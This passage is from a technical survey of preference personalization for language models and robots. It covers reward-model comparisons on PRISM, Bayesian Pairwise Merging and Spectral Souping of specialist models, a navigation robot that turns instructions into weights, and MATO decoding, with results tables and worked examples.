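Lee, Kweon and colleagues tested methods on real choices from PRISM, giving each method one, three, five, seven or nine choices from each new user. They left PReF out of this test because its results were unstable. VRF was the most accurate at every number of choices. Its lead over PAL, the next best, was largest with a single choice, at 1.9 percentage points. With all the available examples, about ten per new user, VRF predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, PAL 60.8% and a shared reward model 60.2%.

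The difference was larger with the most diverse simulated users in PersonalLLM, where VRF predicted 95.1% of new users' choices and the shared model predicted 90.5%. PReF predicted 94.4% of choices for the users in its training data but only 81.1% for new ones. LoRe also did worse than the shared model, at 88.6%. Bose and colleagues had found that LoRe did better than the shared model on the same kind of data.

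### Retests on real choices

Other researchers have repeated some of these comparisons on PRISM's original choices. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested all four earlier methods, with PReF slightly adapted. The table shows how often each method predicted new users' choices.

| Tests by | Shared reward model | PReF | LoRe | VPL | PAL |
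|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | – | 71.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| Rezk and colleagues | 64.5% | 62.7% | 56.5% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | – | 63.1% | 64.0% | 61.4% |

Neither retest reproduced LoRe's ten-point lead, and in both the shared model beat every personalized method in the table. Cai and colleagues' own method, which starts from shared weights, did slightly better, reaching 65.2%. Together with VRF's result, this suggests that a few real choices can improve predictions on PRISM by about one percentage point, far less than the simulations imply. The scores are low, and it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the methods and how much from people choosing inconsistently.

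Personalization worked better where tastes were simple and sharply divided. On a version of the Reddit summaries with two opposing styles, Rezk and colleagues measured 87.0% for PAL and 82.6% for LoRe, compared with 73.7% for the shared model. PReF reached 65.3%, and its results varied widely between runs.

Rezk and colleagues also tested whether each method's reward improves the text that language models write, which is the purpose of predicting choices. They had models write titles for research abstracts, used the reward to steer the choice of words, and measured the overlap in words with the researchers' own titles. With a model of 7 billion parameters, the overlap score was 45.5 without personalization, 45.8 with PReF and 46.0 with either LoRe or the shared reward model. Putting examples of the researcher's earlier preferences in the prompt, selected for their relevance to the new abstract,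 raised it to 48.9. The examples gave no improvement with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, which was probably too small to make good use of them.

Steering word by word requires the reward model to score unfinished text, which is harder than scoring a complete answer. In PReF's human study, the reward model only had to choose among finished revisions. Rezk and colleagues did not test choosing among finished candidates because generating many of them for every reply would be slow.

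## Bayesian Pairwise Merging and Spectral Souping: from choices to a mixture of specialist models

PReF uses a person's weights to choose among finished answers, so the same model writes the answers for everyone. A system can also build a different model for each person by mixing specialist models that each favour one reward dimension, with a coefficient for each specialist. Bayesian Pairwise Merging, from September 2026, estimates the person's weights from their choices and uses them as the coefficients. Four months earlier, *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) proposed fitting the coefficients directly to the choices.

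### The coefficients in Rewarded Soups

Both methods build on Rewarded Soups (Rame et al., 2023), which trains one specialist per reward dimension and averages their parameters. To choose the averaging coefficients, Rewarded Soups draws many sets at random, builds the merged model for each set and keeps the one that scores highest on the user's reward over a sample of test inputs. It does not take the coefficients directly from the user's weights. The search needs no further training, but it requires a formula for the user's reward.

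Rame and colleagues' theory guarantees that if the merged models cover the whole preference front, then for every weight vector some merged model earns the highest weighted sum. That model's coefficients may differ from the weights, but Rame and colleagues suggest using the weights as a shortcut. They tested this on image captions with two specialists, one trained to maximize BLEU-1 and the other ROUGE. Both measure how many words a caption shares with captions written by people. Using the weights as coefficients came close to the best possible mix. But this was an easy test because the two measures are so similar, and Bayesian Pairwise Merging applies the same shortcut to as many as 29 specialists.

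### How Bayesian Pairwise Merging turns choices into coefficients

Shen and colleagues start from a person's pairwise comparisons and the scores of the compared answers. Suppose Karim prefers one summary of a medical report to another. After standardization, his choice scores 1.2 higher for accuracy, 0.6 lower for brevity and 0.3 higher for fluency. The method divides all three differences by the largest, which gives d = (1, −0.5, 0.25), and models his choice as

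P(Karim picks this summary) = sigmoid(w·d / τ).

If his weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), then w·d is 0.4, and the predicted chance is 88% at a temperature τ of 0.2 and 55% at 2. Because of the division, a pair with differences a tenth as large would give the same d. A near-tie therefore counts as much as an obvious choice, as in AMPLe's update.

The method infers the temperature τ together with the weights. Its prior for τ has a median of 2 and puts about two thirds of the probability between 0.7 and 5.4. Users with temperatures in this range are hesitant. At τ = 2, a user has only a 62% chance of choosing the better answer even when w·d = 1, the highest possible value.

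The prior for the weights is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for non-negative numbers that sum to one. It treats all dimensions alike, and a parameter s controls how uneven the weights tend to be. When s is 1, all weight vectors are equally likely, while at 0.2 most vectors have a few large weights and many close to zero. Shen and colleagues used about 0.2 for medical summaries, 0.25 for image captions and 1 for stories.

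A sampling algorithm then draws 8,000 combinations of weights and temperature from the posterior, and the average of the sampled weights becomes the merge coefficients. With no choices, this average weights the specialists equally. Each new set of choices changes the mix without any training for the person's model.

### Whether the best coefficients are the user's weights

One of the method's two assumptions is that people choose according to the formula above. Shen and colleagues prove that if they do, and the pairs vary enough, the estimated weights approach the true ones as the number of choices grows. If people choose differently, the estimate approaches whichever weights best predict choices between the kinds of answers in the pool, so a different pool could lead to different weights.

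The other assumption is that the best merge coefficients equal the user's weights. Whether this is true depends on the specialists, so collecting more choices can't make it true. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which the humour specialist sets to 0 and the helpfulness specialist sets to 1. Each score falls with the square of the distance from its specialist's setting, but helpfulness falls four times as fast. For a user with equal weights, the best setting is 0.8, so the helpfulness specialist needs a coefficient of 0.8. An equal mix would be best for someone with a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness.

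Standardizing the scores would fix the problem in this example, because the helpfulness scores also vary four times as much. But it can't help when the best mix changes from prompt to prompt. As Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolutionary Soups*, a risky question and a safe one offer different trade-offs, so the same weights require different coefficients. On a summarization task, they found that using the weights as coefficients fell short of the attainable utility by up to 24.7%. They instead use a small network to set the coefficients from the text so far, separately at each layer of the model. An evolutionary search produces a varied set of these networks, and the user's weights serve only to pick the one with the highest utility.

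The right coefficients also depend on what each specialist learned. *Bone Soups* (2025) argues that mixing specialists trained on single rewards does not reliably come close to the best model, and proposes training each specialist on a blend of rewards. Suppose each of two specialists puts a weight of b on its own dimension and 1 − b on the other. According to *Merge and Guide* (2025), a user with a weight of μ on one dimension then needs a coefficient of

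(b + μ − 1) / (2b − 1)

on that dimension's specialist. With b = 0.8, a user with a weight of 0.6 needs a coefficient of 0.67, and a user with a weight of 0.8 needs that specialist alone. For a weight of 0.9, the formula gives 1.17, which leaves −0.17 for the other specialist.

Shen and colleagues tested the assumption on their own image-captioning specialists. They used the inferred weights to score the 21 specialists, the equal mix and 20 random mixes on half of the test images, then compared the candidate that had the highest weighted sum with the merged model on the other half. The chosen candidate was always a single specialist, and it scored higher than the merged model in 125 of 126 cases. A single specialist is a merge with one coefficient of 1 and the rest 0, so the inferred weights were almost never the best merging coefficients for the weighted sum they define.

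A higher weighted sum did not mean that users liked the outputs more. For medical summaries, Shen and colleagues picked candidates in a similar way and had simulated users judge the results. With 100 choices per user, the merged models won 91.7% of decided comparisons against the equal mix, while the picked candidates won about 38%. A specialist can raise its own score in ways that readers dislike, and mixing it with others probably reduces this effect. The 24.7% loss that Kong and colleagues report is also in automatic scores, so a person might notice much less of it.

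### Results with simulated personas

The main experiments used 29 specialists for summarizing chest X-ray reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing short stories. The reward dimensions ranged from word overlap with a reference text to the quality of a story's dialogue. Language models played six personas for summaries, six for captions and seven for stories. One summary persona, an emergency doctor, wants the most urgent conclusion first and as briefly as possible, while another, a ward doctor, minds omissions more than length. Bayesian Pairwise Merging received the choices and the scores, but not these descriptions.

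Each persona judged every pair in both orders, and each method received only consistent choices, either 100 or 500 of them. This feedback is cleaner than a real user's first 100 clicks.

Shen and colleagues compared the merged models with several alternatives that use the same specialists. One fits the same choice formula by maximum likelihood, without priors. Another uses the most probable weights in the posterior instead of the average. Ridge regression stands in for the way PReF and LoRe estimate weights, and an adapted version of Spectral Souping allows negative coefficients. In the language-to-weights method, which follows Promptable Behaviors, a language model reads the persona's description and a one-line definition of each dimension, then divides 100 points among the dimensions.

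The remaining alternatives use the choices without estimating coefficients. Best of eight fits a reward model to the choices and uses it to pick one of eight answers generated by the equal mix. Written principles uses a language model to turn the choices into a list of principles, which is added to the equal mix's prompt. Individual training fine-tunes the base model on each persona's choices. The table shows the percentage of decided comparisons that Bayesian Pairwise Merging won against each alternative.

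| Alternative | Summaries, 100 choices | Summaries, 500 | Captions, 100 | Captions, 500 | Stories, 100 | Stories, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 91.7 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 64.3 | 76.1 |
| Base model, no specialists | 76.8 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 81.4 |
| Language-to-weights | 59.6 | 81.9 | 72.0 | 76.2 | 58.9 | 72.4 |
| Ridge regression | 74.9 | 84.1 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 71.5 |
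| Maximum likelihood | 28.4 | 43.9 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 43.4 | 46.3 |
| Most probable weights | 28.9 | 51.1 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 49.5 | 51.9 |
| Adapted Spectral Souping | 24.3 | 50.2 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 33.2 | 33.7 |
| Best of eight | 82.5 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 67.1 |
| Written principles | 74.4 | 88.6 | 48.2 | 59.5 | 44.0 | 52.6 |
| Individual training | 37.9 | 57.6 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 36.1 | 49.0 |

The merged models beat the equal mix on all three tasks and were already ahead after 10 choices. For summaries, however, the equal mix seems to be a weak comparison. The merged models won less often against the base model than against the equal mix, which suggests that mixing all 29 specialists equally made the summaries worse than using no specialists. If ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers count as half a win, the win rates against the equal mix after 100 choices fall to 76.5%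 for summaries, 71.9% for captions and 58.6% for stories.

The advantage over language-to-weights is more impressive because that method used the same description as the simulated judge. A short definition may not be enough to work out which of 29 measures matter to an emergency doctor, especially when several are variants of the same word-overlap score. The choices show how those measures relate to the answers the persona likes.

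Shen and colleagues also tested six pairs of personas, and in every pair each persona preferred the model fitted to its own choices over the model fitted to the other's. Differences in length don't fully explain this. When the children's librarian and literary editor personas judged stories of similar length, the librarian preferred the librarian's model in 54 of 55 decided comparisons, and the editor preferred it in 5 of 49. The simulated preferences did depend on how the personas were described, though. After Shen and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, the ward doctor persona no longer favoured its own model over the emergency doctor's.

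Bayesian Pairwise Merging also lost many comparisons. Maximum likelihood did better on every task at both numbers of choices, winning 71.6% of decided comparisons for summaries after 100 choices. For captions, adapted Spectral Souping won 84.4% against it and individual training won 92.1%. Individual training needs a separate training run for every user, but the other two methods don't. The result for individual training can depend on the judge. In one comparison of summaries after 500 choices, Bayesian Pairwise Merging won 55.4% according to the original judge and 83.3% according to GPT-5-mini. For captions, the two judges agreed closely, at 15.3% and 15.7%.

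### Stable coefficients and better models

One advantage of Bayesian Pairwise Merging over maximum likelihood is that its coefficients depend less on which choices it sees. Shen and colleagues fitted each method to three sets of choices from the same persona and added up the absolute differences between the coefficients. For non-negative coefficients, this distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 2 for mixes with no specialist in common. For summaries, the distance after 100 choices averaged 0.47 for Bayesian Pairwise Merging and 0.81 for maximum likelihood. The personas nevertheless preferred the models built with maximum likelihood.

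Averaging over the posterior may explain this. Suppose a few choices leave two equally likely possibilities, that Karim cares only about brevity or only about accuracy. The posterior mean gives each dimension a weight of 0.5. This minimizes the expected squared error in the weights, but the resulting model may not suit Karim in either case. Maximum likelihood tends to pick one possibility and is sometimes right. Likewise, most weight vectors in the prior for summaries have a few large entries, but their average is an equal mix that hardly any of them resemble. When choices are scarce, the posterior mean stays close to this mix. The ridge regression results are consistent with this explanation. After 100 choices, its coefficients for summaries were even more stable, at 0.35, and the personas liked its models less.

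Adapted Spectral Souping can also subtract a specialist. One of the caption specialists learned to raise the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which goes up with longer words and sentences. A persona choosing captions for a picture book wants a low grade, so that a six-year-old can read the text aloud. If weights had to be non-negative, the method could at best leave this specialist out, but a negative weight pushes the model towards simpler text.

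The two methods also merge specialists differently. Each specialist is an adapter, a small addition to the base model made of two matrices multiplied together. Bayesian Pairwise Merging averages each matrix separately. A coefficient of −1 on a single specialist would flip the sign of both matrices and leave their product unchanged, so this kind of merging can't subtract a specialist. Adapted Spectral Souping adds up the products. When Shen and colleagues merged the products for both methods, Bayesian Pairwise Merging still won only 27.1% of decided comparisons for summaries, 16.9% for captions and 34.7% for stories after 100 choices, so the difference in performance comes mainly from the coefficients.

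### Uncertainty intervals

The posterior provides an interval of plausible values for each weight, as well as the coefficients. To test these intervals, Shen and colleagues simulated users whose weights and temperatures came from the method's own prior and whose choices followed its own formula. The 90% intervals for each weight divided by the temperature contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 choices and 89.2% after 25.

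Intervals from the prior alone, which ignore the choices, did about as well. They contained the true value 89.8% and 89.9% of the time, and they were slightly narrower, with an average width of 0.171 compared with 0.176 after 10 choices and 0.191 after 25. The similar coverage is expected, because if the true values come from the prior, 90% prior intervals and correctly computed 90% posterior intervals both contain them 90% of the time. The test is good evidence that the sampling works, but it doesn't show that the choices narrowed down the weights.

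In further simulations with up to 100 choices, the intervals for the weights themselves stayed at 92% to 100% of their prior width. Ten choices can give direct information about at most ten of the 28 independent directions in which 29 weights can vary, and each choice by a hesitant user adds little. The intervals also depend on the prior being right. When Shen and colleagues doubled s in the fitted prior without changing the simulated users, coverage fell to between 71% and 77%. Nobody knows how real users' weights are distributed, so a 90% interval could be considerably less reliable for them.

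### A check with one person

The only annotator in the human check was one of the authors, who knew the hypothesis. The annotator followed descriptions of two personas, choosing between captions first for a picture book and then for a photography magazine. The system fitted one model to 100 choices for the picture book and another to 89 choices for the magazine.

The annotator then judged captions for new images without knowing which model had written them. Under the picture-book description, the picture-book model beat the magazine model 89 to 5, with 6 ties. Under the magazine description, the magazine model won 93 to 3, with 4 ties. Both models also beat the equal mix, although the picture-book model tied with it on 48 of 100 images. The method can therefore learn a sharp difference in taste from a person's choices, but the annotator was following instructions, and people's own tastes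 may be milder and less consistent.

### How Spectral Souping fits coefficients

Spectral Souping does not need separate reward scores to fit the coefficients, because the specialists' probabilities already reflect what they favour. If a formality specialist gives an answer a higher probability than the reference model does, the answer is probably formal. For each specialist k, Chow and colleagues compute

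R_k(y) = β log(π_k(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π_k(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the specialist and the reference model give to answer y, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. They then find the coefficients λ that make the user's choices most likely under

P(A over B) = sigmoid(Σ λ_k (R_k(A) − R_k(B))).

This is logistic regression, as in PReF, with the specialists' log-probabilities in place of the learned dimensions. The mixed model writes each token a after the text so far, s, with probability

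π_λ(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) × exp(Σ λ_k Q_k(s, a) / β′).

Here Q_k(s, a) is the expected reward when specialist k generates a as the next token, including the effect on later tokens and the KL penalty. The parameter β′ sets the strength of the mix, and the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to at most β′/β. If β′ = β, the formula multiplies the reference probability by each ratio π_k/π_ref raised to the power λ_k.

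Suppose the reference model starts an email with "Hello" 40% of the time, "Hey" 40% and something else otherwise. A formality specialist uses "Hello" 70% of the time and "Hey" 10%. With a coefficient of 0.5 on this specialist, the mixed model uses "Hello" 57% of the time and "Hey" 22%. With a coefficient of −0.5, it uses "Hello" 23% of the time and "Hey" 61%, so the formality specialist can also help someone who likes casual emails. Shi and colleagues' decoding method multiplies probabilities in the same way, but the user has to supply the weights.

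Fitting coefficients to the log-probabilities can also correct for uneven training. If training pushed the formality specialist twice as far from the reference model, all its log ratios would double and its fitted coefficient would halve. The reward scores in Bayesian Pairwise Merging don't measure how far each specialist has moved. However, someone with strong tastes who clicks carelessly would get small coefficients, as in PReF, and therefore a model close to the reference.

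### The error bound and the tests

Chow and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the mixed model can be than a model trained for the user's true weights. The proof assumes that every reward is a linear function of the reference model's internal features. One part of the limit measures how well a mixture of the specialists' token scores can reproduce those of the model trained for the user's true weights. Another measures the mismatch between the true weights and the relative sizes of the coefficients, ignoring their signs. The last part penalizes negative coefficients.

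Even if the specialists can reproduce the needed token scores exactly, the mismatch and the penalty can keep the limit above zero. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the limit isn't tight. It gets worse when coefficients are negative or differ from the weights, although both can be useful in practice.

They tested Spectral Souping with simulated users on three tasks. The first used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Thirty specialists learned different weightings of these qualities, and public reward models simulated the users. For image generation, 32 specialists rewrote a user's prompts over five rounds. For sleep coaching, 15 specialists covered high, medium and low levels of five personality traits, and a language model scored the conversations.

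The mixed models reached 83% of the performance of individually trained models on UltraFeedback, 88% on image generation and 72% on sleep coaching. They also outperformed Personalized Soups, an earlier method that averages the specialists' parameters with heuristic coefficients, even after Chow and colleagues tuned those coefficients. The percentages are shares of a reward, so they aren't comparable with win rates. How good they are depends on the model's score before it adapted.

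Performance fell as Chow and colleagues removed specialists, and it dropped sharply with fewer than seven on UltraFeedback, five on image generation or 13 on sleep coaching. Sleep coaching needed almost all of its 15 specialists, so a larger set might have raised its score. The coefficients can only produce styles that combine the available specialists.

### Recovering weights and finding coefficients that work

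Inferred weights can be useful for training new models as well as for merging existing ones. Shen and colleagues trained new models for medical summaries with the weights they had inferred for the ward doctor and the emergency doctor. The ward doctor preferred the new model to one trained with equal weights in 98.4% of decided comparisons, and the emergency doctor did so in 85.4%. Neither persona clearly preferred the newly trained model to the merged one.

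Merge coefficients are useful only with a particular set of specialists. If a developer retrains one specialist, the best coefficients may change even though the user's tastes haven't. But coefficients fitted directly to choices can compensate for a specialist that changed too much, or reverse the effect of one that favours something the user dislikes. These coefficients may produce answers the user likes even if they describe the user's values poorly.

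The win rates against the equal mix are therefore good evidence that the coefficients from Bayesian Pairwise Merging work for simulated users. They are much weaker evidence that its weights are accurate, because the personas preferred the models from maximum likelihood even though its estimates of the same weights were less stable.

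## From written instructions to weights: a navigation robot with a memory of rules

A user who knows what they want may prefer to say it once instead of making a hundred choices. Turning a user's words into weights has had mixed results so far. ChatGPT's weights in Promptable Behaviors only roughly matched the experts', and Bayesian Pairwise Merging did better than weights that a language model wrote from a description of the user. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, by Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, adds a memory in which the robot stores each instruction as a rule for certain situations. The robot works out new weights when its surroundings change.

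### From a sentence to a path

Suppose a shopper tells the robot to keep clear of people. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, first describes the picture from the robot's camera. It lists the objects and their approximate distances, the type of room, the lighting and whether anyone is present, and adds a sentence or two about the scene.

A language model called the *rule updater* then turns the instruction into a rule, such as "in a supermarket with people present, keep a large distance from them". It takes the conditions from the user's words where it can, and fills gaps from the description of the scene. It can add the rule to the memory, change an existing rule or delete one that the new instruction contradicts. It doesn't add rules that conflict with reaching the goal or avoiding collisions. The memory holds the rules in plain English with explanations, so the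 user can read and correct them.

Another language model, the *preference translator*, takes the scene and the rules that apply to it and returns four weights between 0 and 1, one each for a short route, distance from obstacles, distance from people and speed. For the shopper, these might be (0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3). Unlike most weight vectors, they don't have to sum to one.

The vector is the input to a weight-conditioned policy based on the navigation system of de Heuvel and colleagues, which chooses the robot's forward and turning speeds. With a high weight on distance from people, the robot takes a wider path around the shopper. When nobody is in view, the rule doesn't apply and the weight can fall again. Unlike the inference in Promptable Behaviors, the system can therefore represent wishes that depend on the place.

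The language steps are slow, however. Describing the scene took 9.6 seconds on average, updating the rules 5.9 and choosing the weights 3.3, or about 19 seconds in total for a new instruction. The robot keeps driving with the old weights in the meantime. At 0.2 metres per second, it would cover almost four metres, further than in any of its test runs without an instruction. If a person steps into view, the robot could pass them before the weights change, although it would still try to avoid a collision.

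### Tests of the separate parts

Sethuraman and colleagues compared six vision-language models on 70 photographs of indoor scenes. They chose Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was the fastest and named the type of room correctly in 98.6% of the photographs. But it recognized only 53.6% of the objects, and the best model at this recognized 54.2%. If the model doesn't recognize the glass bottles in a scene, a rule about them has no effect.

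They tested the preference translator on 27 scenes with hand-written target vectors that used only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. Mistral Large 2.1 had an average error of 0.10 per weight, GPT-4o 0.14 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.44. Gemini's error on distance from people was 0.81, so it often gave a low weight where the target was high, or the reverse. An error of 0.10 is small enough to distinguish low, medium and high weights, but the test can't show whether a user would be happier with 0.8 or 0.9.

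The instructions in this test were also unusually complete, because the researchers had asked participants in a user study to comment on route length, distance from people and obstacles, and speed. Someone who just says "keep clear of people" gives no information about the other three weights.

In the user study, 24 people wrote instructions for indoor scenes and rated the resulting rules on a seven-point scale. Rules from Mistral Large 2.1 scored 6.35 for ease of interpretation, and rules from GPT-4o scored 6.08. The models' explanations scored 5.88 and 5.29, respectively. The two models did not differ significantly in ratings of their explanations or their choice of rules. The researchers did not run these participants' vectors on a robot, so the ratings show that people understood the rules, but not whether they would have liked the robot's behaviour.

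### Trials with a real robot

The researchers then tested the whole system on a Toyota robot at three sites, with five runs for each instruction. The table shows the averages.

| Site | Instruction | Speed (m/s) | Distance from people (m) | Path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | None | 0.23 | 1.01 | 2.82 |
| Office | Keep away from people | 0.17 | 1.25 | 2.66 |
| Office | Slow down near people | 0.09 | 1.07 | 2.83 |
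| Home | None | 0.24 | 1.42 | 3.26 |
| Home | Keep away from people | 0.09 | 2.01 | 3.88 |
| Home | Take a short route | 0.09 | 1.94 | 2.96 |
| Supermarket | None | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.31 |
| Supermarket | Keep away from people | 0.12 | 1.23 | 3.28 |
| Supermarket | Keep away from glass bottles | 0.19 | – | 2.59 |

When the user asked for distance and a person was in view, the translator set that weight to at least 0.8. The robot then stayed 24% to 42% further from people than it did without an instruction. In the supermarket, the instruction about bottles increased the robot's distance from them from 0.94 to 1.06 metres. This change was smaller because the aisles left little room.

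Every instruction had the intended effect, but some also changed behaviour that the user didn't mention. When told to keep away from people, the robot also slowed down at all three sites. In the home, the instruction to take a short route shortened the path by 9% but cut the speed by more than half, so the trip took roughly 33 seconds instead of 14. A user in a hurry would probably not call this efficient. The translator may have changed weights that the instruction didn't mention, an earlier rule may still have applied, or the policy may have been unable to shorten its path without slowing down.

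### What a sentence leaves open

Suppose Lena has a robot with three objectives: speed, distance from people and distance from fragile objects. Its weights are (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), in that order. It can take one of three routes, each with an invented score out of ten for each objective. Route P passes close to a person and scores (9, 2, 7). Route Q avoids the person but runs along a shelf of glasses, and scores (7, 8, 2). Route R is a long detour around both and scores (2, 8, 9). Lena tells the robot to be more careful around people.

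| Reading of the instruction | New weights | Total for P | Total for Q | Total for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change yet | (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| A little more weight on people, less on both other objectives | (0.44, 0.30, 0.26) | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Much more weight on people, less on both other objectives | (0.31, 0.50, 0.19) | 5.1 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Much more weight on people, less on speed only | (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 4.9 | 6.0 | 7.1 |

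Each reading is reasonable and leads to a different route. If Lena wanted only a small change, the robot stays on route P. If she wanted a large one, the route depends on whether some of the extra weight is taken from the weight on fragile objects, which she never mentioned. The last two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the usual measure of accuracy would hardly distinguish them.

Words such as "slightly" and "much" specify an amount only loosely. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, divide working time among three tasks. The instruction asked for more time on innovation and used one of ten words to describe how much more. With "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", the model gave innovation 50% of the time in each of 30 runs. "Moderately" produced a median of 45%, less than "slightly", and "drastically" produced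 70%.

When the prompt stated the current share, that share affected the result more than the choice of word did. From a share of 75%, all ten words led to a median of 80%. From 89%, "significantly" produced no change in any of the 30 runs, while "drastically" usually raised the share to about 91%. Tabach did not give this task to people, who might also disagree about what these words mean.

When the user hasn't mentioned some objectives, a system could consider every weight vector that fits the instruction and act only if the same option is best under all of them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes this rule for language models that judge answers against several criteria. No route is best under all three readings of Lena's instruction, so under this rule the robot would ask her or state the extra assumption it makes.

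Language models don't reliably follow this rule by themselves. Pan and colleagues gave six models 1,345 pairs of answers in which each answer was better on at least one criterion, and told them not to pick a winner in such cases. With reasoning turned off, the models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the pairs. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both display orders, that answer was better on more criteria, as if all the criteria had equal weights.

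Models with reasoning turned on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 tests when they received the scores directly. But when GPT-6.1-sol read the answers instead of scores and had no stated trade-off to apply, it failed to state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem. When a person's stated preferences left a comparison open, the models almost never answered "can't decide", even when the preferences were in plain language.

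An instruction may also leave open where it applies. If someone in a kitchen asks for more distance, they might mean in this kitchen, in every kitchen or everywhere. The rule updater fills in missing conditions from the current scene, so it could turn a general wish into a rule for kitchens. The user would then have to repeat the request in the living room.

The effect of any weight depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. In the original navigation system of de Heuvel and colleagues, the robot loses 10 points for time at each step. It also loses points for closeness to a person: 10 at 0.3 metres, about 3.5 at one metre and none beyond two metres. At equal weights, the time penalty for a step taken one metre from a person is about three times the closeness penalty. No weight could make that robot prefer a distance of three metres to two, because the closeness penalty is zero at both.

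Readable rules give users a chance to correct such misunderstandings. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), participants saw their inferred preferences in plain language and could edit them. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, the edits made predictions of their other choices more accurate. A system can also check its interpretation of a request with the user before it acts. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a taxi that restates a request as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and asks the passenger to confirm. This would catch a confusion between faster and slower, but the passenger doesn't confirm how much more carefully the taxi should drive.

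### How consistent the numbers are

A language model may also give different numbers for the same instruction. The robot's translator chooses a new vector whenever the scene changes, so this variation could change the robot's behaviour even if the user's wishes stay the same.

Studies of related tasks suggest that the variation can be large. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) repeatedly asked models for the same probabilities and found an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Telling the models how their answers would be scored typically shifted the answers by 0.12, and by 0.22 for a Llama model. The order of the objectives can matter too. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models scored business ventures on eight criteria, and reordering the criteria significantly changed GPT-4o's scores on all eight and GPT-5's on five.

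In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 assign weights to the criteria for judging answers to a prompt, then checked how often the weighted sum picked the answer that people preferred. Averaged over six benchmarks, equal weights were right 73.0% of the time and GPT-4.1's weights 73.2%. On two benchmarks, GPT-4.1's weights did worse than equal weights. A method that averages several sets of weights from the model reached 74.5%, so random variation in the weights was probably part of the problem.

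Their own method reached 75.7% by asking the model which of two criteria matters more. It asks about every pair in both orders and treats the two criteria as equally important if the replies disagree. Otherwise, the more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. Suppose the multiple is 2 and the model's replies rank distance from people above both speed and distance from objects, with those two tied. The weights are then 0.5 for distance from people and 0.25 for each of the others.

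When the replies aren't fully consistent, the method calculates the weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of all comparisons. If the replies contradict each other too much, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, the model compares the pairs again. Yang and colleagues chose the multiple separately for each benchmark, which may have helped their method, although accuracy changed little for multiples of 2 or more.

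Contradictions are common when a language model fills in such a table. In *CritLens* (2026), only 67 of 117 tables passed the usual test of consistency. An automatic repair made all the tables pass by changing the judgments as little as possible. Consistent judgments can still be wrong about what the user wants, and the prompt may not include how much each objective matters to a particular user.

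### MATO: adjusting the weights while writing

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) starts from preferences written in plain language, such as "use concise language", and changes the weight on each as it generates the answer. The user can supply the starting weights, which were equal in the main test. The method needs no training and no reward models.

For each wish k, MATO calculates a score R_k for the answer so far. It uses the same log ratio as Spectral Souping, but compares the language model's probabilities with and without the wish in its prompt instead of using trained specialists. A low R_k suggests that the answer has neglected the wish, so MATO raises its weight:

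new weight of k ∝ starting weight of k × exp(−R_k / τ).

Here τ controls how far the weights can move from their starting values, and is unrelated to the noise level. Suppose a user wants an answer that is both expert and accessible, and starts with equal weights. If R is 2 for expertise and 1 for accessibility, and τ is 1, the weights for the next token are 0.27 and 0.73. A user who started with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would get 0.60 and 0.40. MATO then applies these weights to the model's predictions under the separate wishes, combines them with its prediction under a prompt that contains all the wishes, and amplifies the result.

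The researchers tested MATO on 945 questions, each with four wishes, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 on each wish. With Llama-3.1-8B, 73% of MATO's answers scored at least 3 on all four wishes, compared with 66% when the wishes were just written in the prompt and 68% for the best alternative. With Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75%, 70% and 74%. Only part of the improvement came from adjusting the weights. In a test with a smaller model, this adjustment raised the average score from 2.88 to 2.99. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a model trained to follow weights.

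R_k measures how much a wish changes the model's predictions, not how well the answer satisfies it, though R_k tends to rise with a judge's scores. If a model is already polite, adding "be polite" to the prompt changes little, so R_k stays close to zero. MATO could then raise the weight on politeness even though the answer needs no more of it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation doesn't make R_k comparable between wishes.

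MATO doesn't infer what the person wants, and its developers explicitly leave that out of scope. Its weights change in response to the unfinished answer, so they shouldn't be stored as a description of the user.

### Preference Orchestrator: predicting weights from the prompt

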